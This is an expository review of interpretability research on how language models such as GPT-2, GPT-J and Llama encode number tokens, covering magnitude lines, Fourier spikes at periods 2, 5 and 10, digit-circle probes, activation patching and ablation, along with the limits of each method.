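# How language models combine magnitude and periodic codes in number tokens

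## Number tokens, Fourier analysis and how representations are tested

Language models store numbers as vectors, which are long lists of learned values. When the text "36" enters a model such as GPT-2 or Llama, the model looks up the vector for it and uses that vector as the starting point for any computation with 36. Several research groups have analyzed these vectors in open models, whose internal values anyone can inspect, and have found a good deal of order in them.

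To answer the prompt 36+59= with 95, a model must get both the approximate size and the last digit right. The last digit is 5 because 6+9 ends in 5. Neither property determines the other, since 15 and 995 also end in 5 and a number close to 95 can end in any digit. Number vectors appear to represent the two properties in separate components. The magnitude component changes slowly as the number grows, so it tracks approximate size, while the periodic component repeats at a fixed interval, so it tracks a remainder such as the last digit. Models may also compute the two properties separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit.

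### How tokenizers cut up numbers

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and the model has one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. A number token is a whole integer that the tokenizer treats as one unit. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) explains that most tokenizers get their vocabulary by compressing a large body of text, regardless of what digits mean. The integers that have their own token therefore vary from model to model.

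| Model | Integers with a token of their own |
|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 0 to 520, and some larger ones |
| GPT-J | 0 to 361 (with a leading space) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0 to 557 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 to 999 |
| Gemma 2 | 0 to 9 |

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives 520 as the largest single-token number for GPT-2-XL. But *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 819 single-token integers below 1000 for the same model, so 520 is probably where the unbroken run of single-token integers ends. The ranges for GPT-J, Pythia and Llama come from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025).

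According to *IGC* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B splits numbers of more than three digits into groups of three from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. Early Llama versions, the Qwen models and Gemma 2 use one token per digit.

The tokenizer also determines how much of an answer the model must work out at once, because a model produces one token per forward pass (one run through all its layers). Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, use the example 347+231=578. A model with whole-number tokens must produce all three digits of 578 in one pass, where a random guess succeeds one time in a thousand. A digit-by-digit model makes three separate predictions, each with a one-in-ten chance of a correct guess. To separate the effects of input and output, they trained small four-layer models on three-digit addition, using all four combinations of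 whole-number and digit-by-digit input and output, with the units digit written first. At the equals sign, all three digits of the result could be read from the whole-number-output models by the last layer, but only the first digit could be read from the models that output single digits. The input format made little difference.

This is a good reason to study whole-number tokens first, because a single vector has to encode everything about the number. It also means the findings may not hold for Gemma 2 or Qwen.

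### From embedding to logits

All the models in the table are transformers, and a few of their parts come up again and again. The embedding is the learned vector with which a token enters the model; e(n) below stands for the embedding of the number n. At each token position the embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Zhou and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ as

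h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Attn is the output of the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from earlier positions. Only attention can carry information about 36 and 59 to the equals sign, where the model must produce the answer. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms the information already at a single position. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP.

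The model multiplies the final residual vector by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. After the prompt "36+59=", the token "95" should have the highest logit.

Because layers only add to the stream, a researcher can also multiply one layer's output by the output matrix to see how much that layer adds to each answer's score. Zhou and colleagues do this for GPT-2-XL and get a row of scores, one for each number from 0 to 520. These scores can be analyzed in the same way as the embeddings.

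### Waves along the number line

Put the number vectors in order, 0, 1, 2 and so on, and follow a single coordinate from one vector to the next. It traces a curve along the number line. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any such curve as a sum of waves. Fu and colleagues apply it to all coordinates at once:

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), with the sum running over n = 0, 1, …, N−1

N is the number of number tokens, ν = k/N is the frequency for k = 0, 1, …, N−1, and the period T = 1/ν is the interval after which the wave repeats. The formula multiplies each vector by the wave's value at n and adds up the products. If a coordinate rises and falls in step with the wave, its products add up to a large total; otherwise they mostly cancel. The squared length of F(ν) measures how much of that wave the vectors contain across all coordinates. A Fourier spike is a peak in this quantity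 at one period.

Zhou and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the Fourier spectrum of GPT-2-XL's embeddings. Kantamneni and Tegmark found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's residual stream just after the first layer. A gradual trend with number size instead shows up mainly at the lowest frequencies. Zhou and colleagues divide low from high frequencies at k = 50, which is a period of 10.4 for their 520-step range, so the last digit, with a period of 10, falls just on the high side. The researchers chose this cutoff, and it doesn't follow from the transform.

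Suppose one coordinate is +1 for the even digits from 0 to 9 and −1 for the odd ones. At ν = 1/2 the wave is also +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, so all ten products equal +1 and F(1/2) = 10/√10, or about 3.16. At all the other frequencies, the products sum to zero, so parity is a single wave of period 2.

The last digit of n is the residue n mod 10, the remainder after dividing n by 10. It is the same for 7, 17 and 57. The simplest way to store it is as a pair of coordinates, cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10), which puts the ten residues on a circle, 36 degrees apart, so 7 and 57 are both at 252 degrees. Each residue has its own point, so a wave of period 10 is in principle enough to identify the last digit.

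In practice one circle gives a blurry answer. A logit is a weighted sum of coordinates, and a score built from this circle alone is 81% as high for the neighboring digits as for the right one. Faster waves sharpen it. Any pattern that repeats every ten steps is a sum of a constant and waves that complete 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 cycles in ten steps, with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. (On whole numbers, waves with 6 to 9 cycles have the same periods as those with 4 down to 1.) These waves are the harmonics of period 10. If d is the distance between a candidate digit and the right one, the pattern "1 for the right digit, 0 for all others" is exactly

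(1/10) · [1 + 2cos(2πd/10) + 2cos(2πd/5) + 2cos(2π·3d/10) + 2cos(2π·2d/5) + cos(πd)]

Adding the waves in the bracket one at a time, and leaving out the constant, gives these scores:

| Periods included | Right digit | Best wrong digit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| 10, 5 | 4.00 | 2.24 | 1.76 |
| 10, 5, 3.33 | 6.00 | 1.62 | 4.38 |
| 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 |
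| 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5, 2 | 9.00 | −1.00 | 10.00 |

A perfectly clean signal for the last digit requires all five waves. GPT-2-XL's embeddings have no spike at period 3.33, but the other four waves, at the strengths above, still give the right digit a total of 7 and every wrong digit at most 1. All five periods stand out in the logits of a copy of GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on multiplication.

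A real network can use even fewer periods. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, with one token per digit. They could reconstruct its final-layer vectors from a constant and waves of periods 10, 5 and 2. The vectors vary most along a direction that encodes parity, and the next two directions contain the period-5 circle. The digits therefore sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Parity and the remainder after division by 5 are enough to identify each digit, since 7, for example, is the only odd digit that leaves remainder 2.

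However, a spike in the spectrum does not guarantee that the residue is readable. Fu and colleagues proved that the total power at the harmonics of T measures only how far apart the *average* vectors of the T residue classes lie. A linear readout of the residue cannot beat chance if that power is zero, but even when it is large, the numbers within each class may still scatter so widely that the classes overlap. A spectrum alone is therefore weak evidence, and the obvious next step is to try reading the residue out.

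### Probing

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as n mod 10, from a model's vectors. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes linear probes for periodic codes in a Llama model, using prompts of the form a+b=. For each period from 1 to 150, one probe predicts the sine of the sum's angle and another predicts the cosine. The probes fit well at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and these fits began to appear around layer 15.

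Scores need a correction for guessing, since random guesses get parity right half the time. Fu and colleagues use Cohen's κ, which for T equally common residues is (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T). An accuracy of 55% gives κ = 0.5 on the last digit but only 0.1 on parity.

A successful probe on held-out numbers shows that the vectors contain the property in a form simple enough to extract, but not that the model uses it. A flexible probe may also compute part of the property itself. Baeumel and colleagues suspected this in their 2026 addition experiment, when a small neural network used as a probe found digits in middle layers that a linear probe missed. A failed probe does not show that the property is absent either. In the same experiment, a probe that looked for digits on a circle found almost nothing in models that got about 85% of sums right, so the digits had to be there in some form, presumably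 not a circular one.

### Activation patching

Researchers test whether a model uses a vector by changing the vector and measuring the effect on the output. Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run. For example, in Kantamneni and Tegmark's set-up, one could run the model on 36+59= and save the residual stream at the position of 36, then run 21+59=, replace the vector at 21 with the saved one, and measure how much the logit of 95 rises. They average this rise over 100 pairs of prompts. They also patch in a fitted version of the vector, such as a helix built from a line and several circles. If the fitted version raises the logit about as much as the original, the fit has kept most of what the model needs for the task.

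A positive patching result applies only to the difference between the two prompts, and only to the kind of prompt tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The numbers 36 and 21 differ in size, last digit and parity, so this patch cannot show which of the three mattered. Swapping 36 for 46 instead changes the size but keeps the last digit.

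Patching from a correct run into an altered one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If the answer needs both components A and B, restoring only A does not recover it, but damaging only A ruins it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also raises the risk that a transplanted vector may conflict with the activations around it and put the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

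Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally cannot determine whether one component's effect depends on another. For example, if a patch to one attention head adds 0.5 to a logit, it might not add 0.5 if an earlier head had also changed. In their idealized case, with straight-line connections and hypotheses up to cubic terms, single patches cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of the hypothesis space for two components and 71.4% for five. The problem may be modest in practice. When they tested one known connection in GPT-2 small directly, the effect changed by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. But that circuit handles names in sentences, and arithmetic could behave differently.

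### Ablation

In ablation, researchers remove part of a model's computation and observe how its answers change. The crudest method sets a component's output to zero, and a slightly better one sets it to its average over many prompts. Both remove everything the component carried, relevant or not. Zhou and colleagues use a more selective method for numbers: they replace a layer's output with the nearest vector that contributes no waves of chosen frequencies to the number logits. This can remove the low-frequency waves and keep the high-frequency ones, or the reverse. The resulting errors are as informative as the drop in accuracy, because a model that has lost only the ability to get the last digit right should still give a number close to the correct answer.

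A large drop in performance after an ablation shows that the model relied on what the researcher removed, provided the removal did not push the vectors outside their normal range. A small drop is harder to interpret because some networks contain backup components that take over when the usual component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70% of the drop. An ablation with little effect may therefore have removed a component that the model normally relies on heavily.

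## How a number's size is stored

Researchers usually look for a magnitude component with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most (the first principal component), then the direction at right angles to it along which the set varies most, and so on. PCA does not use information about which number each vector represents, so if the vectors fall in numerical order along the first component, size must be one of the main ways they differ.

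### The line from 0 to 99 and the break at 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran PCA on GPT-J's residual stream just after the first layer. For the numbers 0 to 99, position along the first component changes almost linearly with the number. A logarithmic scale would instead put about half the distance from 1 to 99 between 1 and 10.

They also found that the distance between two numbers' vectors grows in proportion to the gap between the numbers for single digits, and more slowly than the gap over the full range from 0 to 99. If the vectors contained only circles of period 10 or less, the distance would rise and fall every ten steps without growing overall, so they must also contain a slower component.

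The line ends at 99. When Kantamneni and Tegmark included all numbers from 0 to 360, the first component jumped sharply at 100. They concluded that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space and restricted their study of addition to inputs below 100. Every number from 0 to 360 is a single token, so the jump does not come from the tokenizer splitting longer numbers.

Other models have the same kind of break. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters for jumps at 10 and 100. For the jump at 100, Cacioli took 13 numbers from 70 to 130, averaged each number's vector over four sentences and measured the distance between every pair. Cacioli first modeled these distances using only the difference in the logarithms of the two numbers. Adding a fixed extra distance for pairs on opposite sides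 of 100 improved the fit at every layer examined in all six models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best correlation with the measured distances rose from 0.44 to 0.68. A made-up boundary at 150 brought almost no improvement. Llama 3 has a single token for 99 and another for 100, which again rules out the number of tokens as the cause. The model seems to have learned from text that two-digit and three-digit numbers are different kinds of thing.

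### Reading size with a probe

Models other than transformers also have a size component. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang et al., 2019) found that GloVe and word2vec, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, accurately encode magnitude for numbers up to 1,000.

The best-known probing study of language models is Zhu, Dai and Sui's *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024). They gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. These models tokenize each digit separately, so the probe for an input number used the residual stream at its last digit. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer.

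The title is easy to misread because the probes predicted log₂(x) instead of x. Zhu and colleagues used the logarithm because the numbers covered such a wide range. They found a direction along which log₂(x) increases steadily, but did not test whether x itself would fit better or worse.

The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. With equal shares of 2-digit to 10-digit numbers, a probe that had learned only to count digits would explain about 99% of the variance in log₂(x), an R² of about 0.99. The predictions from the first layer of Llama-2-7B look much like the output of such a probe, with numbers of the same length forming horizontal bands. By layer 10 the predictions lie close to the true values, and in late layers they become noisier again.

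By a stricter measure, predictions fell within 1% of the true number less than half the time at every layer. An error of 1% is only 0.014 on a log₂ scale that runs from about 3 to 33, but computing an exact sum requires much more precision. More flexible probes, with a hidden layer of 256 units, did no better.

Results also depend on the text around the number. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that linear probes of log₂(x) in Mistral-7B reach an R² above 0.998 on synthetic data, but only 0.51 on numbers from scientific papers. A probe could still predict held-out numbers from such papers with a median error of 19%, accurate enough to tell 50 from 100 but not 50 from 51.

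The vectors do contain the missing precision, but in a form that these probes do not capture. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built probes from sine waves and tested them on numbers left out of training. In most tests across six models, the sine-wave probes recovered the exact value more than 90% of the time, and they outperformed the earlier kinds of probe, including the one from Zhu and colleagues.

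Zhu and colleagues tested whether Mistral-7B uses the size direction when it adds four-digit numbers. They pushed the residual stream along the direction that their probe had found for the answer. Pushing at layers 14 to 19 made the model output a larger number 73% of the time, far more often than pushing along a control direction. This is decent evidence of a causal effect, but they counted any larger number as a success. For example, the answer to 2936+3519 changed from the correct 6455 to 12515.

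A second experiment suggests that the model does not use some of the size information. The vector at each digit encodes the value of the number so far, so a probe can read 567 from the vector at the 7 in 5678. Zhu and colleagues replaced this vector with the one from the same position in 9999, which should encode 999. The model then answered as if the input were 5698, so it had used only the single digit from that position and not the running value.

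### Linear or logarithmic spacing

On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 500 and 1,000 is the same as the gap between 1 and 2, because the second number in each pair is double the first, whereas on a linear scale it is 500 times as large. Psychologists have long proposed that people place numbers on a logarithmic mental line, and AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues looked for a similar scale in language models in *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025).

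They sampled numbers from 1 to 20 and from groups of 40 around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Each prompt showed a few numbers copied across an equals sign, then a new number and an equals sign, after which the model had to copy the new number. They projected the vector at the final equals sign onto one direction and averaged the positions within each group. Their scaling index is the ratio of each gap between neighboring groups to the previous gap. It is 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where the gaps are equal. An index below 1 means larger numbers are compressed more than on a logarithmic scale.

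| Model | Rank correlation with size (PCA) | Scaling index (PCA) | Scaling index (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

In five of the six models, the first principal component puts the numbers in nearly the right order, with spacing that is roughly logarithmic or even more compressed. In Llama-3.1-8B it barely orders them, so that model's index means little.

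The last column uses partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction that varies most closely with a given target, here the number itself. The index goes up in every model, though Mistral's 14.87 has such a large standard deviation (8.28) that it is compatible with a linear scale. AlQuabeh and colleagues think that PLS distorts the spacing and PCA preserves it. But a projection can only show variation already in the vectors, so it seems fairer to say that different directions through the same model's vectors have different spacings.

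String length is also a confound, because larger numbers have more digits. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues tested random letter strings of increasing length. In Pythia-2.8B, the letters gave a rank correlation of 0.89 and an index of 0.53, almost the same as the numbers did, although the first component explained only 16% of the variance for letters, compared with 31% for numbers. At least part of Pythia's number line may therefore reflect string length.

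*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the most detailed case for logarithmic spacing. Its main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity", averaged each number's vectors and computed the distances between all 325 pairs. In Llama's best layers, differences in log size explained 83–88% of the variance in these distances, compared with 14–32% for plain differences. The logarithmic fit was better than the linear one at all 16 layers examined in both models. It was also better in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, though the fit was looser.

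String length is less of a concern here because 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens in Llama 3. Cacioli also estimated that log size explains 55–63% of the variation in distances, while digit count explains only 8–15%. However, the study compared only three shapes (linear, logarithmic and power-law), and Cacioli notes that any smooth compression would produce similar correlations. Changing the size direction also affected the model's comparisons most in layers other than those with the clearest logarithmic pattern.

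Of the 26 numbers in the study, 12 are no larger than 20, where linear and logarithmic scales differ most, and 16 end in 0. Numbers that end in 0 have the same residue for periods 2, 5 and 10, so circles with those periods add nothing to the distances between them. This helps to isolate size but leaves the study almost unable to detect periodic components. Cacioli planned to check for periodicity only if the smooth curves fitted badly, and never ran that check.

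In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found that language models' judgments of how similar two numbers are reflect both how close the numbers are in value and how similar they are as strings of digits.

Zhu and colleagues' probes also predicted a logarithm, so their work conflicts little with Cacioli's result, although Cacioli describes them as having found linear spacing and presents the result as settling the disagreement. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests the two kinds of spacing directly in another model. It reports that when Qwen3-4B-Base compares two lengths, the difference between their logarithms is much easier to decode than the plain difference.

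Logarithmic spacing should make large numbers harder to tell apart, unless their vectors are also less scattered. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured how much a number's vector moves from sentence to sentence. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this scatter shrank as numbers grew, roughly as n to the power −0.19 along the size direction, whereas in people and animals this kind of scatter grows in proportion to the number. The decrease is far too small to offset the narrowing gaps between numbers. Between 10 and 1,000, the scatter falls by a factor of 2.4, while the logarithmic gap between one integer and the next falls by a factor of about 100.

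Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, examined how much of a number's vector reflects its value in embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. These models turn a whole piece of text into one vector, so the results do not apply directly to number tokens. For decimals between 0 and 1, a linear regression recovered the value with an R² of at least 0.95, but the first principal component explained at most 40% of the variance. Recovery was less accurate for signed integers of up to 20 digits, with Google's R² dropping as low as 0.48. When the integers included both positive and negative numbers, the first component mostly encoded the sign.

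Logarithmic spacing along a single line would produce the opposite pattern, with the first component explaining all of the variance and the R² of a linear fit to evenly drawn decimals no higher than 0.75. The value is therefore easy to read from these vectors, but most of their variation lies in other directions. Davies and colleagues call this extra variation noise, which it is if one wants a continuous scale, but in open models some of it is the periodic structure that addition depends on.

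These findings are compatible with the straight line in GPT-J, which covers every integer from 0 to 99 just after the first layer. The logarithmic results come from much wider ranges, mostly later layers and other models. Size appears to be compressed across several powers of ten in most of the models tested. Nobody has shown that it follows a logarithm exactly, and the result depends on which numbers and which direction the researcher picks.

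### A straight line or a long wave

The Fourier transform adds another ambiguity, because it describes everything as waves, including things that are not waves. Suppose one coordinate of the number vectors simply equals the number, so that its values are 0, 1, …, N−1. Leaving out the constant factor 1/√N, its transform at index k is

S = Σ n·wⁿ, with w = exp(−2πik/N) and the sum running over n = 0, 1, …, N−1

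Multiplying S by w and subtracting the result from S gives

S − wS = (w + w² + … + wᴺ⁻¹) − (N−1)·wᴺ

For k between 1 and N−1, wᴺ is 1 and the bracket adds up to −1, so the right-hand side is −N and S = −N/(1−w). The distance between 1 and w on the unit circle is 2 sin(πk/N). The size of the transform is therefore

|S| = N / (2 sin(πk/N))

For N = 1000 this gives:

| Index k | Period | Size of the transform |
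|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 159,155 |
| 2 | 500 | 79,578 |
| 10 | 100 | 15,918 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,618 |
| 200 | 5 | 851 |
| 500 | 2 | 500 |

The coordinate is a straight line with no wave in it, but its spectrum is very strong at the longest periods. The transform treats the 1,000 values as one cycle of a repeating pattern that rises to 999 and then drops back to 0. This sawtooth is a sum of waves of every frequency, and the slow ones are the largest. The longest wave accounts for 61% of the line's variance, and the waves with periods of 100 or more account for 94%. Strong low-frequency power is therefore expected from a plain line and is not evidence of a long wave.

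Spikes at short periods are much safer evidence of a periodic component. The line's contribution changes smoothly from one period to the next, so it cannot produce an isolated peak at period 10. A line that rises by 999 adds 1,618 at k = 100, while a wave of period 10 and height 1 adds 500. A wave with a height of only about 3 would therefore match the line's contribution, so even a faint periodic component can stand out.

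Conversely, part of a long wave can look like a line. Between 0 and 99, a cosine wave of period 200 falls steadily from 1 to almost −1, and its correlation with the number is −0.99. The nearly straight first component in GPT-J could therefore be half of such a wave. Larger numbers would normally distinguish the two, because a wave would turn back at 100 while a line would continue. This test is difficult to apply to GPT-J because its first component breaks at 100.

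The distances between GPT-J's vectors also do not show whether the scale is compressed or evenly spaced. They grow more slowly than the gap between the numbers, as they would on a compressed scale. But an evenly spaced line combined with a circle of period 100 would have the same effect, because two points on a circle stop moving apart after half a turn.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran into this problem when they fitted GPT-J's vectors with a helix, which combines a linear term with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Most of the fitted directions are nearly at right angles to one another, but the direction for the period-100 sine overlaps with the direction for the linear term. This is probably because the sine and the linear term are strongly correlated, which makes it hard to separate them in a regression. Over 0 to 99, the period-100 sine has a correlation of −0.78 with the number, while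 the cosine's correlation is only −0.02. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they are cautious about low-frequency components, but they kept period 100 because it was strong in the spectrum and because people count in base 10.

Subtracting the best-fitting straight line before taking the transform would only partly help, because the bend of a logarithmic curve and the jump at 100 are also slow changes and would still show up at low frequencies. The filtering experiments by Zhou and colleagues on GPT-2-XL have a similar limitation. Filtering out the low frequencies removes a line, a logarithmic curve, a jump between two-digit and three-digit numbers, and a true wave of period 100 together, so the experiments can show that the model depends on slowly changing information but not what shape that information has.

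## How residues are stored

Zhou and colleagues found spikes in GPT-2-XL's embeddings at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, well above the other short periods. Waves with these four periods all repeat every ten numbers, as the last digit does. When Zhou and colleagues sorted GPT-2's number vectors into ten clusters, the clusters separated numbers by size and by whether they were multiples of 10.

In April 2026, Fu and colleagues reported the same peaks, at periods 2, 5 and 10, in transformers from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and in language models with other architectures, such as Mamba and xLSTM. The older word vectors GloVe and FastText have them too. The peaks also appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

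A coordinate that is 1 for multiples of 10 and 0 for all other numbers contains all five harmonics of period 10, like the clean last-digit signal described earlier, but it cannot distinguish 3 from 7. A probe given only this coordinate gets the last digit right at most 20% of the time, by answering 0 for multiples of 10 and the same nonzero digit for everything else. The spikes could therefore come from vectors that store little more than whether a number is round, so researchers have to check whether the digits can be read out.

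### Reading one digit at a time

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) began with the mistakes models make in addition. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For 132+238+324+139=833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o made the same kind of error once the sums had fifteen numbers.

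When two numbers differed in only one digit, Llama correctly identified the larger one 94% of the time if the units differed, 97% if the tens differed and 92% if the hundreds differed. A model that relied on size alone should be much more accurate at comparing 121 with 821 than 121 with 128.

These patterns suggested that the model stores each digit separately, and Levy and Geva built a probe to test this. For each layer and each digit position, they fitted a matrix P with two rows so that

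P·h ≈ [cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]

Here h is the residual vector at the number's last token, and t is the number's base-b digit at the position being probed. The probe places the digit on a circle, and dividing the angle of P·h by 2π/b gives t. The probes were fitted on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. A number counted as correct only if the probes got all its digits right.

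| Base | Llama 3 8B, average from layer 3 | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average from layer 3 | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 13% | 28% |
| 3 | 6% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| 9 | 7% | 11% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| 2000 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

Probes using base 10 clearly work better than those using other bases in both models. This is less surprising for Mistral, because its tokenizer gives each digit its own token and attention only has to collect the digits at the last position. Llama 3 has a single token for 375, and nothing in that token shows that the number contains a 3, a 7 and a 5, so the model must have learned this from text. Without further fitting, the probes also decoded 68.6% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty" at Llama's layer 14.

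The table does not compare the bases on equal terms. A number up to 2,000 has at most four digits in decimal but up to eleven in binary, and one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. In base 2000, the whole number is a single position on a circle, where adjacent positions are only 0.18 degrees apart. The low scores for other bases therefore do not show that the corresponding residues are missing.

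The units digit of a number n is the residue n mod 10. The tens digit is not a residue, but it is closely related to n mod 100. On a circle of period 100, the number 57 sits at 57 × 3.6 = 205.2 degrees. On the tens-digit circle, it sits at 5 × 36 = 180 degrees, which is 205.2 rounded down to a multiple of 36. A separate circle for each digit is therefore a very similar description to a set of waves with periods 10, 100 and 1,000, so a successful tens-digit probe is not enough to distinguish them.

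Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses the digit circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversing the number's vector at layer 3 along the two directions of one digit's probe. Reversal moves a point to the opposite side of the circle, so it should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10. Editing the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact target 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. Between 47% and 50% of the answers were close to the target, for example with the right digit changed but off by one. A similar edit along a linear size direction gave the exact target in less than 1% of cases.

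The circles have some causal effect, but the exact hit rate is low, and to get it Levy and Geva had to scale the reversed part up by a factor of 19, the largest value at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may also hold the number in other forms, or that some of the information has already moved to later positions before layer 3. Adding zero also tests little more than copying the number.

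### Reading the whole number from waves

A model has only one embedding for each number, so a probe for exact values must identify numbers it never saw in training. It can do this only if the embeddings follow a regular pattern that the probe is built to use. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) compared four assumptions about that pattern: a straight line, a logarithmic curve, binary digits and sine waves.

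Their sine-wave probe works in three steps:

1. It projects the embedding onto 100 learned directions.
2. It describes each candidate number from 0 to 999 by the values of a fixed set of sine and cosine waves at that number, and maps this description into the same 100 dimensions.
3. It scores every candidate by how well the two vectors match and picks the best.

Because the waves are defined for every number, the probe has a description of 42 even if it wasn't trained on the embedding of 42. It beat the other three probes in nearly every Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 model, with close to perfect accuracy in most. As a check, Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, and accuracy fell to zero.

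The probe uses slow and fast waves together, and a slow wave can act as a rough substitute for a linear code for magnitude. The probe's success shows that the vectors encode the exact number in a regular way, but it doesn't show that each residue has its own distinct circle.

OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the sine-wave probe does poorly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model can therefore add well without visibly periodic embeddings. Either OLMo 2 32B stores numbers in some other regular form, or its later layers build the pattern.

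Kadlčík and colleagues also asked whether badly stored numbers cause arithmetic errors. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Their addition test used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number in it. It appeared in about 0.4% of the pairs but in 4.6% of the errors. There was no such excess in subtraction, where 4, 977 and 999 appeared in about 0.6% of the pairs and 0.4% of the errors.

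They then adjusted the four embeddings until the probe decoded them correctly, and changed nothing else in the model. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. The test is direct, but it covers only four numbers.

In a follow-up, the universality paper presented at ACL 2026, Štefánik and colleagues tested how similar the pattern is across models. They first compared the similarities between number vectors in eight models. These similarities matched more closely across models for numbers than for 1,000 random tokens, though the Phi models matched the others less well. They also ranked the Fourier frequencies by strength, and the same 63 frequencies ranked highest in all the models.

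That second result is weaker than it sounds. Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff (above a trivial few) with perfect agreement. Some of the shared frequencies are probably also slow ones, which any component that encodes a number's size would produce.

The pattern also persists inside the models. A probe fitted at one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B can decode numbers at most other layers. When Štefánik and colleagues fitted a probe on all layers but one, it decoded numbers from the remaining layer with close to 100% accuracy, except when that layer was the first or last. They attribute most of this consistency to the residual stream, since layers only add to it. In the middle layers, a few waves are enough to identify the number, while the first and last layers spread the information over many more.

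The vector at the last token of a long number also contains information about earlier parts of the number. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe recovered the preceding token 99% of the time, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

Probes fitted on ordinary prose and word problems also worked on bare sums, but probes fitted on bare sums did not work on ordinary text. Most other studies of number vectors use bare sums or single numbers, so their probes may be less accurate on numbers in ordinary text.

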